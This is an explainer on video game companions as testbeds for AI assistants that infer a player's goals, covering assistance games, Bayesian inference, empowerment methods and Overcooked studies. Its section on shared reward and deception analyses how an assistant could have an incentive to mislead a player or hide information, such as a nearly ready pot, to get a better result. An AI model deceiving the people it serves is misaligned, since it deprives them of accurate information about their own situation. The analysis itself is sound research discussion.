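# Video game companions as tests of AI that infers what a player wants and helps

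## Game companions and why researchers study help in games

A video game companion is a computer-controlled character that acts on the player's side. Most companions fight, carry things or talk. Artificial intelligence researchers also use them to test whether a program can work out what a person wants from what the person does, and then help with it.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test in Minecraft, a game in which people build things out of cubic blocks. The player has a particular house to copy, and an assistant helps without seeing the design. An assistant here is an AI agent whose task is to advance another person's goal without being told all of it. When the player marks out the edge of the foundation, the assistant digs out the inside. When the player places the first few blocks of the roof, the assistant continues the pattern while the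 player works on another part of the house. When the assistant builds the walls too tall, the player removes one of the extra blocks and the assistant removes the rest.

### What people mean by a companion

The word "companion" also covers programs that do much simpler jobs. The most common is the scripted ally, which follows rules its developers wrote in advance. Zhang, Zhao and Simeone (2026), in *What Can I Do for You*, note that most computer-controlled characters in real-time games still work this way, largely because learning programs are hard to train and deploy across varied games. Scott and Khosmood (2018), in *A Framework for Complementary Companion Character Behavior in Video Games*, write that the companion often ends up as "a lackey that follows scripted behavior".

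One of the better game companions is Ellie, who accompanies the player through most of *The Last of Us*, a survival game. Kill Screen's *How Ellie’s pathfinding made you love her* reports on a talk by Max Dyckhoff, the engineer responsible for how the game's allies move, about the rules she follows. She stays close to the player. Every so often she throws a bottle at an attacker or, very occasionally, hands over a health pack. Enemies ignore her when she runs ahead, so she cannot give away the player's hiding place. None of these rules requires estimating what the player wants, because the developers already knew that from designing the fights and the story.

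An ally that obeys commands gets its goal directly from the player. *F.A.C.U.L.* (2025) presents one for first-person shooters, where the program has to match the player's words to an intention and to objects in a three-dimensional scene. Ambiguous wording makes this harder. Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler case, a virtual-reality puzzle in which the player tells a companion which stone to push. In a pilot with ten volunteers, the companion carried out 46 of 48 commands correctly on the first attempt.

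The assistant in the Minecraft scene has to fill in what the player leaves unsaid. Scott and Khosmood built an early, fairly modest version for a tower-defence game, in which the player builds and repairs structures to hold off waves of enemies. Their companion predicted the player's next move from a record of that player's earlier moves. If something blocked the predicted move, the companion looked for an action that would clear the way. Otherwise, it could help with the current job, start on the predicted one, or do whatever most improved the state of the game. When it took the last option, it ruled out any action that would interfere with the player's predicted move, even if that action would raise the score. Scott and Khosmood call this complementary help and contrast it with mimicry. A companion that only copies can't do anything the player has not already done, so it can't provide much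 of the help a player might want.

A companion can act on its own without inferring the player's goal, though people easily confuse the two. In another version of Zhang and colleagues' puzzle, the companion solves the entire puzzle alone, without instructions. It doesn't need to infer the goal, because every player faces the same puzzle and the game gives the program the positions of the stones and their targets.

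### Winning, enjoyment and time spent

A companion can help a player win without making the game more enjoyable, and researchers cannot tell from either winning or enjoyment whether the player will play longer or come back.

Ellie's developers found that a companion can help the player win but make the game less enjoyable. Once they let her shoot, she killed so many enemies that the game became too easy. They improved the game by making her a worse fighter. They lowered her rate of fire, added an animation in which she looked indecisive, and, while she was off-screen, had her shoot at enemies who did not exist.

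Researchers have made the same sort of adjustment. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes inserting seven idle steps before each step of the AI cook in an experiment with a cooperative cooking game. In earlier trials, people had felt uncomfortable when the AI was much faster than they were and they could add little to the score. The delay presumably lowered the score. Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly, with 24 participants who each played every version of the puzzle. Workload was lowest when the companion did everything, but that version also reduced enjoyment, challenge and the players' sense of autonomy.

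Time spent playing is easier to measure than enjoyment. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that retention (whether players keep coming back) is observable but is "not a direct measure of enjoyment". Someone can love a game, finish it in a weekend and never open it again, while someone else logs in daily out of habit. A finding that a companion "improved play" is therefore incomplete unless the researchers specify whether enjoyment, retention or time spent playing increased.

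### Why games suit the research

The strongest reason to study help in games, at least for research on unstated goals, is that the experimenter can decide who knows the goal. Outside a game, an experimenter usually has to check whether an assistant guessed right by asking the person it helped, who may be unsure or may say yes just to be polite. In the Minecraft task, the experimenters give the player a house design, hide it from the assistant, and can then compare the finished blocks with the design.

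Games also produce complete records of play. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) collected sessions of two people cooking together in a simplified version of the game *Overcooked*. They kept 12 to 17 usable sessions for each kitchen, each recording every move by both cooks. This is little data by machine learning standards, but it was enough to train a rough imitation of a human player.

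Mistakes in a game do very little harm. A player can break a misplaced block, for example. Before choosing an action, Scott and Khosmood's companion saved the game, tried out each candidate at top speed, scored the result and restored the saved game. Players had to put up with a black screen in the meantime. A household robot can't undo its actions by restoring a saved game. Speed also matters for training, because learning programs often need far more practice than any person could sit through. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that many video games can run thousands of times faster than real time.

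People are also willing to play. The cooking experiment with the slowed-down AI drew 60 volunteers through an advertisement on a public platform. Over 90 per cent of them had never played *Overcooked*, and each was due to play 24 scored games after a warm-up.

However, a game can make experiments easy to run and still leave it unclear how well the results apply to a real office or kitchen. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, used a survey of researchers to list what a good test setting needs. Their list includes adjustable difficulty, detailed measurement of both process and outcome, and tasks that people cannot do well without coordinating. They treat relevance, or how directly the test task carries over to the real one, as a separate dimension, and they found no established way to measure it.

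### The research version of *Overcooked*

Much of the work on cooperation uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* built by Carroll and colleagues. In the commercial game, players are chefs who rush to prepare various meals. The research version is a small grid with two cooks and only onions, dishes and soup to handle. At each time step, a cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves something depending on what the cook is facing. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. Carroll and colleagues scored rounds of 400 time steps, so a score of 200 means the cooks delivered ten soups in that time.

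The difficulty comes from the floor plans, of which there were originally five:

- *Cramped Room* is so small that the cooks keep bumping into each other.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each cook a shorter path to a different part of the job.
- *Coordination Ring* is a loop, and the cooks have to avoid meeting head-on.
- *Forced Coordination* separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone.
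- *Counter Circuit* rewards passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them round it.

Both cooks are trying to make soup, and the program's reward specifies that goal, so the AI cook has to infer only what its partner is about to do. Carroll and colleagues give an example from *Asymmetric Advantages*. The human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the AI cook faces a pot that still needs an onion. Because of where each of them can reach, the quickest joint plan is for the human to add the onion and the AI to deliver the soup. But the human seems to be going for a dish. If the AI plans as though its partner were perfectly efficient, it will also go for a dish, and the pot will stay unfilled.

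Wrong assumptions about how a person will play do more damage in cooperation than in competition, so a program's strength at chess or Go is a poor guide to how helpful it will be. Carroll and colleagues show this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the program prepares for the human's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the program aims for an outcome worth 8 points to each player, but the human makes a mistake and each gets 1.

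Other games add different problems. Minecraft has an enormous range of possible goals, since the player could be building almost anything. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards but their own and may give only limited hints. Programs can develop private codes for these hints. Carroll and colleagues cite programs that came to use "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand. Shooters add time pressure, and *F.A.C.U.L.* puts the acceptable delay at 100 to 800 milliseconds. Such allies have already reached the public in shooters, including PUBG Ally, a voice-enabled teammate whose live deployment is a subject of the AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026).

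### Some terms from machine learning

A *reward* is a number that measures how well a learning program is doing. In the research kitchen it is 20 for a delivered soup, and in the Minecraft task it is plus one for a correct change to a block and minus one for an incorrect one. A *policy* is the program's rule for choosing what to do, often written as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. In *reinforcement learning*, the program plays many rounds, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The designers define success but not how to achieve it, so if their definition is wrong, the program will learn the wrong behavior.

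A cooperative program needs a partner to train with. In *self-play*, the partner is a copy of the program itself, which is easy to arrange and produces copies that work together smoothly. The alternative is a *human model*, a program that predicts or imitates what a person would do. Carroll and colleagues used *behaviour cloning* to make theirs, training a program on recorded human games to predict the person's next action from the state of the kitchen, without using a reward. They trained one model as a practice partner for their AI cook and another, on separate recordings, to stand in for people in the test.

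A *language model* is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and follow written instructions. To use one in a game, developers have to convert what happens in the game into text and convert the model's replies into speech or actions. Zhang and colleagues' software turned the player's speech and the positions of the stones into text, sent the text to OpenAI's GPT-4, and turned the reply into speech and one of two permitted actions, walking to a stone or pushing it.

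### What each kind of evidence can show

What a result about game companions can show about help outside the experiment depends heavily on the kind of evidence.

Theorists can prove what an ideal assistant would do in an assistance game, a mathematical model in which a person and an assistant share one reward but only the person knows what it rewards. Finding out whether real people behave as the model assumes requires observing them. Simulations replace the person with a program, so researchers can run thousands of rounds and vary one thing at a time, but the findings are about that program rather than real people. When Carroll and colleagues repeated their simulated comparison with 60 people recruited online, the AI cook still benefited from practising with a human model, though less than it had in simulation. They suspect that real people learn to work around an awkward partner, which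 their artificial humans could not do.

Experiments with people remove that doubt but usually leave others, because they tend to cover one game and one short session. Researchers can test for transfer by changing the partner, the kitchen, the game or the whole setting and checking which results still hold. Luo and colleagues insist that a program that does well with familiar partners still needs its own evaluation with new ones, even though a new partner is the smallest of these changes.

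Commercial releases reach far more players, for far longer, than laboratory studies do. They show that a companion can run outside a laboratory, but they provide little evidence of whether it helped unless the company compares players who have the companion with similar players who do not. Audits, surveys and court records provide even less evidence about goal inference, but they can document how products treat their users, what users report about themselves, and what companies have had to disclose or defend. For companions whose makers profit from longer play, this may be the most useful evidence available.

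## Theory: how an assistant infers a goal and decides when to help

An assistant that does not know the player's goal has to estimate it from what the player does, then decide whether the estimate is good enough to act on. Theorists treat both problems with one model, the assistance game. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which the person just works on the task. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the person may also deliberately teach the assistant.

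### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a human (H) and an assistant (R, for "robot"). It consists of:

- a set of states S, where a state s is everything about the game at one moment, such as where the cooks are standing and what is in each pot
- two sets of actions, Aᴴ for the human and Aᴿ for the assistant, which need not be the same
- a rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) that gives the probability of each possible next state
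- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where each value θ describes one goal, such as tomato soup or a particular house
- a reward r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players receive
- a probability distribution over starting states and goals, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

At the start, chance picks θ and reveals it only to the human. The assistant knows how likely each goal was beforehand and nothing more. At every step both players see the state, choose an action and see what the other one did. If the human follows policy πᴴ and the assistant follows πᴿ, their joint expected return is

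J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

J is the discounted reward that the human and the assistant collect together, averaged over the possible goals and chance events. The best assistant for a given human has the policy that maximizes J.

An assistant can share a person's reward without wanting the same things for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and should learn to bring that person coffee, but should not start wanting coffee itself. The robot's objective is always to get the human what the human wants, and only its information improves.

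The problem becomes much simpler if the human follows a fixed policy. The assistant can then treat the human's behaviour as one more fact about how the game works, like the time soup takes to cook. To predict what happens after its own action, it averages over what the human might do:

T′(s′ | s, aᴿ, θ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), summing over the human's actions aᴴ

Only one decision-maker is left, and the only thing hidden from it is θ. Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Fern and colleagues picture it as a set of copies of the game that all look the same, one for each goal. The assistant is placed in one of them without being told which.

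A single-agent problem can still be very hard. Fern and colleagues proved that theirs is PSPACE-complete even when every action in the game world has a predictable result, so nobody knows a method for solving every case in reasonable time. However, their proof uses a contrived case where the person's actions reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. People who are cooking or building usually reveal their goals much sooner.

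Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that an optimal assistant can forget the history of the game as long as it keeps track of the current state and its *belief*, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible goal. This makes the problem easier. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational.

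### Estimating the goal

The assistant updates its belief with Bayes' rule. When the human takes action a in state s, the new probability of goal g is

P(g | history, a) = P(g | history) × π(a | s, g) / Z

Here π(a | s, g) is the probability that a person with goal g would take action a in state s, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Probability shifts toward goals that make the action likely and away from goals that make it unlikely. If every goal makes the action equally likely, the belief does not change.

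The assistant needs a human model to supply π(a | s, g). A common choice is the *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann* model, in which people usually pick good actions but sometimes do not:

π(a | s, g) = exp(K × Q(a, s, g)) / Z(s, g)

Q(a, s, g) is how well a person with goal g can expect to do by taking action a now and playing perfectly afterwards. K sets how reliably people choose the better action, and Z(s, g) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a cook has two possible moves and one is better by one point, the cook picks the better move 50 per cent of the time when K is 0, 80 per cent when K is 1.39 and 94 per cent when K is 2.77.

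Overestimating a person's skill can be as bad as underestimating it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how much skill a robot assumed in a simulated navigation task where an artificial person demonstrated routes to it. The robot did best when it assumed an intermediate level of skill. When it expected random movement, it learned nothing from the demonstration. When it expected perfect movement, it predicted the same route for many different goals, so the person could not show it which goal was right.

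### Deciding when to help

An invented example shows how an assistant turns a belief into a decision. A cook is making either tomato soup or onion soup, each with a prior probability of 0.5. The cook steps towards the tomatoes with probability 0.8 if making tomato soup and 0.3 if making onion soup. The assistant gains 6 points for helping with the right soup, loses 10 for helping with the wrong one, loses 1 for each step it waits, and scores 0 for doing nothing.

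The cook takes one step towards the tomatoes. The assistant's belief in tomato is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727

Helping with tomato soup is worth 6 × 0.727 − 10 × 0.273 = 1.64. This is better than doing nothing, but the assistant should also consider watching for one more step. There is a 66 per cent chance that the cook moves towards the tomatoes again, which would raise the belief to 0.877 and the value of helping to 4.03. Otherwise the belief drops to 0.432, and the assistant does nothing because helping with either soup would lose points on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6636 × 4.027 − 1 = 1.67, slightly more than helping now.

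| Steps towards the tomatoes | Belief in tomato | Value of helping with tomato | Value of waiting one step, then deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.727 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.877 | 4.03 | 3.03 |

After two steps the assistant should help. Tomato would still be the best guess whichever way the cook moves next, so another observation can't change the decision, and waiting only loses a point. The margin after one step is narrow partly because the assistant is allowed only one more observation. If it may keep waiting after an ambiguous step, waiting is worth at least 1.97.

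In a real game the possibilities branch too quickly for this kind of calculation, and designers use shortcuts. Fern and colleagues scored each action separately for every goal, as if the goal would become known straight afterwards, and averaged the scores by belief:

H(s, a) = Σ P(g | history) × Q_g(s, a), summing over goals g

This shortcut overvalues waiting. In the soup example, it gives waiting a value of 5 points regardless of the assistant's belief (6 for correct help on the next step, minus 1), so the assistant waits until a third step raises its belief to 0.95.

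Fern and colleagues tried two versions of the shortcut with 12 computer science students in a simulated kitchen with eight recipes. The assistant could open cupboards, fetch ingredients, mix and heat, but not pour, because pouring is irreversible. One version assumed that the assistant would help perfectly from the next step on, so it tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the others. It cut the students' actions by 54 per cent. The other version assumed that the assistant would act once and then leave the person to finish alone, which makes waiting look worse. It stepped in more readily and cut actions by 64 per cent. Both figures compare the students' actions with the number a perfect player would need without help, so they probably understate the savings for ordinary players.

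### CAPIR: goal inference at game speed

*CAPIR* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) adapted this approach to a game called *Collaborative Ghostbuster*. The player controls a shepherd who hunts three ghosts through a maze, and the assistant controls a dog. Ghosts usually run away when either comes near, and only the shepherd can shoot, so the two have to trap a ghost between them. The assistant has to work out which ghost the player is after.

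The obstacle was the number of states. In a maze with m open squares and n ghosts there are about m to the power n + 2 possible arrangements, which for 100 squares and three ghosts is ten billion. Nguyen and colleagues split the game into subtasks, each of which is to catch one particular ghost. A subtask involves only the shepherd, the dog and that ghost, so it has about a million states. The method then works as follows:

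1. Before play starts, the program solves each subtask separately. This gives a value Qᵢ for every pair of moves by shepherd and dog in every state of subtask i.
2. During play, the program first allows for a change of mind. In the illustration Nguyen and colleagues give, the player sticks with the current ghost 80 per cent of the time and switches to another 20 per cent of the time. The program shifts its belief between the ghosts accordingly.
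3. It then watches the player's move and applies Bayes' rule. The human model is the Boltzmann model, with the added assumption that the player expects the dog to respond in the best possible way.
4. It chooses the dog's move with the highest average value, weighting each subtask's Qᵢ by the belief in that subtask.

The heavy computation happens before anyone plays. The computation during the game grows roughly with the square of the number of subtasks, so three ghosts require very little. Step 4 uses the same kind of shortcut as Fern and colleagues, so the dog never makes a move just to find out what the player wants.

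Nguyen and colleagues tested the dog with 20 graduate students. Each student played five levels twice, once with the program controlling the dog and once with an expert player from the research team controlling it. The students did not know who controlled the dog, and after each level they said which dog had been more useful. On the first three levels, more than half of the ratings were ties or favoured the program, and completion times were close. On the fifth and largest level, fewer than a third of the ratings favoured the program, though more than half did so or were ties. Students took 4.3 per cent longer to finish that level with the program than with the human expert.

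The dog did worse on the fourth level, where the layout let the player follow a path that could have led to any of the three ghosts. Each step was about equally likely under every goal, so applying Bayes' rule barely changed the dog's beliefs, and it took several turns to settle on the right ghost. The human helper worked it out faster. The dog needed another source of information, such as the player's words or a good guess about which ghost people tend to chase first, because a better algorithm for updating beliefs would not have fixed the problem.

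### Helping without estimating the goal

Another school of thought tries to avoid the guess entirely. Instead of working out where the player wants to go, the assistant makes it easier for the player to get anywhere. The quantity it increases is the player's *empowerment*. Over a horizon of T steps, the empowerment of a state s is

𝓔(s) = max I(a₁, …, a_T ; s_T | s)

I is *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing the player's actions reduces uncertainty about the state that follows. The maximum is over all the ways the player could choose those actions. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the player can reach. A player with blocks on all four sides can only stay put, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. If the assistant removes one block, it rises to 1 bit, and if the assistant clears all four sides,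 it rises to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

Game researchers had already used this idea for companions. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes earlier work on companion characters that maintain both their own empowerment and the player's, which leads them to protect and help the player. It also notes that calculating empowerment takes a very large amount of computation as the time horizon grows. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) uses the same measure to create enemies, testing characters that lower the player's empowerment.

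Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, or Assistance via Empowerment, compared this approach directly with goal inference. In their simulation, heavy blocks trap an artificial person in a small grid, and the assistant can move the blocks but cannot see where the person wants to go. With four blocks around the person in the middle of the grid, the results were:

- Goal inference with two candidate goals, including the right one, succeeded every time and took 2.6 steps on average.
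- Goal inference with every square as a candidate succeeded 50 per cent of the time.
- Goal inference with two candidates, neither of them right, succeeded 55 per cent of the time.
- Empowerment succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps.

The failures occurred when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal and the person stood next to it and waited. Since the person had stopped moving, the assistant got no more evidence and never corrected itself. An assistant that tried to raise the person's empowerment would have moved the block. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is the better method when the list of goals is short and correct, and they suggest combining it with empowerment.

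They also ran an experiment with 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The assistant shared the controls and could override the player, but could not see the flags. Computing empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the program simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the final positions were spread. People landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary learning assistant and 33 per cent when its reward included a small bonus for this spread. With the bonus, the lander also moved more slowly and steadily and was easier to steer. This is good evidence that empowerment can improve an assistant, but weaker evidence that it can replace goals, because both assistants were rewarded during training for landing in the right place.

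A later method depends less on random simulation. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the human's current action and later states, given how the human actually behaves. Options the person never uses no longer count. A neural network learns to estimate effective empowerment from recorded play, and the estimate becomes the assistant's reward.

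Myers and colleagues tested the method in the research version of *Overcooked*, with an artificial partner trained to imitate people. Their average scores were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

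The new method came first in all three kitchens, but against weak baselines. An assistant pressing buttons at random beat reward inference in Cramped Room and roughly matched it in the other two, so the results provide little evidence of how a well-built goal-inferring assistant would compare. The partner's goal was also always to make soup, so the experiment tested whether an assistant can cooperate without receiving the reward, but not whether it can cope with a person whose goal is uncertain.

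Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming. They trained a language model to complete code only as far as the next words were predictable, leaving the real decisions to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.2 per cent for the other assistant, and it interrupted them less often, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. The assistant did not need a list of goals, but it did need to predict what the person would write next, which over a few lines of code is similar to inferring what they are trying to do.

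### When more options are not what the player wants

Reaching a goal often means giving up options. In *Lunar Lander*, Du and colleagues found that when they gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the assistant overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, where it could still go in many directions. Sometimes this prevented it from landing at all. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which leaves a family with fewer choices about where to go on holiday. Nobody would want an assistant that discouraged people from having children for that reason. The same problem arises in the soup kitchen, where putting three tomatoes in an empty pot leaves only one of the two soups possible.

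Myers and colleagues proved a link between empowerment and reward. For a noisily rational human and a sufficiently long time horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the human's average expected reward. The proof assumes that the human's possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states of the game. Real players' rewards are not spread this way. Almost every state of a kitchen is one no cook wants to reach, and an assistant that preserves access to all of them may spend its effort on the wrong ones. Because the bound applies to an average over all possible rewards, a particular player could still do badly.

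Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to repair this by measuring power in terms of goals. For each goal a person might have, they calculate C, the discounted probability that the person would attain it. Individual power is then the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities, each raised to a power ζ:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summing over possible goals g

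Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, which squares the probability of reaching each goal and so favours reliable options. Leaving discounting aside, someone who can be sure of either of two goals has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50 per cent chance at each of four goals has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The calculation also accounts for how people actually behave, so a door that the player would never think to open adds little. Heitzig and Potham do not let the assistant estimate which goal the person has. Their working hypothesis is that it can be both useful and safe without doing so, and they leave the experiments to a later paper. This is a big assumption, because a player who plainly wants tomato soup would get no more help with it than with any other possible goal.

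Increasing one person's options can also reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated 400 small grid layouts, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They counted how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant acting at random. Goal inference did no better than empowerment, and sometimes much worse. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the goal-inferring assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96 per cent of layouts, compared with 27 per cent for the empowerment assistant. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. In a multiplayer game, a companion that serves only one player could easily get in the way of the rest of the team.

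### What goal inference assumes

Goal inference is reliable only when the human model is correct, the player's goal is on the assistant's list, and that goal does not change.

In the soup example, suppose that the dishes are next to the tomatoes and the cook always fetches dishes first. A cook making either soup then steps toward them with probability 0.8, so the steps carry no information and the belief should stay at 0.5. An assistant that still uses 0.3 for the onion cook will reach a belief of 0.877 in tomato soup after two steps, estimate the value of helping at 4.03 and start on tomato soup. The true value is 6 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = −2. Waiting for a third step would not help, because it would raise the assistant's belief to 0.95 while the true probability stayed at 0.5.

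People may also depart from the human model because they know the assistant is watching. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, so making two staples gives the most value on their own turn, 1.02. But a robot designed on the assumption that people maximise their immediate reward would infer a clear preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. A sensible user therefore has a reason to violate the robot's assumption, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that designers should expect this. A player who exaggerates a step towards the tomatoes to signal their goal is doing the same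 thing.

The assistant can also err because the player's goal is missing from its list. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so if the cook is making mushroom soup and the list has only tomato and onion, the assistant will still become confident in one of those. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the list in advance and that it is unclear how to learn one from observation, because goals, unlike actions, cannot be observed directly. They add that an incomplete list can still be useful. This seems right for a kitchen with eight recipes, but much less so for a game where people can build whatever they like.

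Fern et al. and Hadfield-Menell et al. also assume that the goal stays fixed for the whole game. Suppose a cook takes ten steps towards the tomatoes and then switches to onion soup. An assistant that assumes a fixed goal needs to see eight steps in the other direction before it considers onion soup more likely. An assistant that uses CAPIR's rule, which assumes a 20 per cent chance of switching at every step, needs to see only one. But the probability it assigns to tomato soup never rises above 0.88, however many steps the cook takes towards the tomatoes. Heitzig and Potham doubt that an assistant can reliably identify people's goals at all, so they try to do without them.

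### Shared reward and deception

Laidlaw and colleagues also claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive. They contrast these games with training on human ratings, where an assistant can earn a high score by fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the true state of the game and the player's real goal. An assistant that hides a spoiled soup from the cook gains nothing, because there is still no soup to deliver.

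This argument is plausible, but Laidlaw and colleagues do not prove it, and it holds only under certain conditions. The most important is that training uses the player's actual goal, as it does in their Minecraft task. Developers of most other assistants have to use ratings, purchases or behaviour to estimate what people want. If an assistant can influence that estimate, it again has an incentive to do so. A company that rewards a companion for keeping people playing is training it on a different reward from the player's.

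The argument also depends on what the player can see and how they react. In the formal model, both sides see the whole state and each other's actions, and only the human has private information, so the assistant has very little to conceal. If the assistant can see things that the player cannot, honesty is still safe with a perfectly rational player who shares its reward, because that player can ignore any information that does not help. Real players can't always do this. For example, a cook might stop whatever they are doing each time they hear that a pot is nearly ready, and lose a delivery as a result. An assistant rewarded only for soup would then do better to keep quiet about the pot, or even to hide it.

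An assistant that shares the player's reward has no incentive to mislead the player to look good, but it still has an incentive to do so when that would produce a better result. Removing that incentive too would require the reward to count the player's wish to know the truth. An assistant with a wrong model of the player could also mislead someone who would have handled the truth well.

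## Simulation studies: training and testing helpers with artificial players

Researchers mostly train helpers with artificial players, so a helper has no reason to learn how to handle anything those players never do.

### Why self-play fails with strangers

A program that learns a cooperative game through self-play, by playing with copies of itself, develops habits that only those copies share. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two players who meet face to face and can pass each other on either side, as long as their choices match. Two copies that practise together settle on one side, never meet anyone who prefers the other, and so never learn to adjust.

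Carroll and colleagues saw habits like this in their research kitchens, where self-play cooks played with people in ways that work well with a copy of themselves. In *Coordination Ring*, the cooks usually moved as if all traffic went in one direction for a given part of the job, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In *Asymmetric Advantages*, they used only the top pot and waited for its soup while their human partner filled the bottom one. In *Cramped Room*, they kept to one route to the serving counter even when a person was standing in it and another route was free.

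### The founding study

Carroll and colleagues asked whether an AI cook would do better with people if it practised with an imitation of them. Below, "practice clone" and "test clone" refer to their two behaviour-cloned models of human players.

The clones were fairly crude. They sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into their partner over and over, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place. Most of the clones scored about as well as an average person in three kitchens, but they did much worse in *Forced Coordination* and *Counter Circuit*.

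The study compared several kinds of cook:

- one that learned in self-play
- one from a population of agents that trained together, with altered copies of the best agents regularly replacing the worst
- one that started in self-play and gradually switched to playing with the practice clone
- the practice clone itself
- planners, which calculate good moves instead of learning them, and which were practical in only two kitchens

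The self-play and population cooks scored very well with partners of their own kind but much worse with the test clone, where they struggled to match even the practice clone, which had only learned to imitate people. The cook that had trained with the practice clone scored higher than they did, but lower than a cook that had trained with the test clone.

A planner did well when it had an exact model of its partner. When it used the practice clone as its model but played with the test clone, it got stuck in loops, even though both clones came from the same pool of recordings. A planner that relies completely on its model of a human can do very badly when the model is slightly wrong.

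In the experiment with 60 people, each person played all five kitchens with one of the three cooks trained by reinforcement learning. The cook that had practised with the clone scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for first in the other two. In some kitchens, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people. Its results were weaker in *Forced Coordination* and *Counter Circuit*, where the clone imitated people poorly.

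Another possible explanation for these results is that the clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so practising with it exposes a cook to more situations. Its resemblance to people might then not matter. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population training had not helped and planners, which can handle any situation, showed the same pattern. But they accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. Later work suggests they were right to leave this possibility open.

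### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues dropped the human recordings and relied on variety. Their method, *fictitious co-play*, has three steps:

1. Train 32 cooks separately in self-play, each from a different random starting point. They never meet, so they can settle on different habits.
2. Save each cook at three stages: before any training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This produces 96 partners, from beginners to experts, at no extra training cost.
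3. Freeze these partners and train a new cook with partners drawn from them at random. The partners can't change, so the new cook has to adapt to them.

The new cook's policy π maximizes its average return over the K partners in the pool:

(1/K) Σ J(π, πₖ), summing over partners πₖ

J is the average joint return from the assistance game. The cook can raise it by working out from a partner's early moves what sort of partner it has.

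Saving the unfinished cooks turned out to be essential. Strouse and colleagues compared the full method with a version that used only the finished experts, and counted deliveries in rounds of 540 time steps:

| Test partner | All three stages | Experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play cooks | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained cooks | 8.6 | 1.0 |

One likely reason practising with incompetent partners helps so much is that people spend much of a round standing still. An expert copy hardly ever does this, so a cook trained only with experts has not learned how to respond to it.

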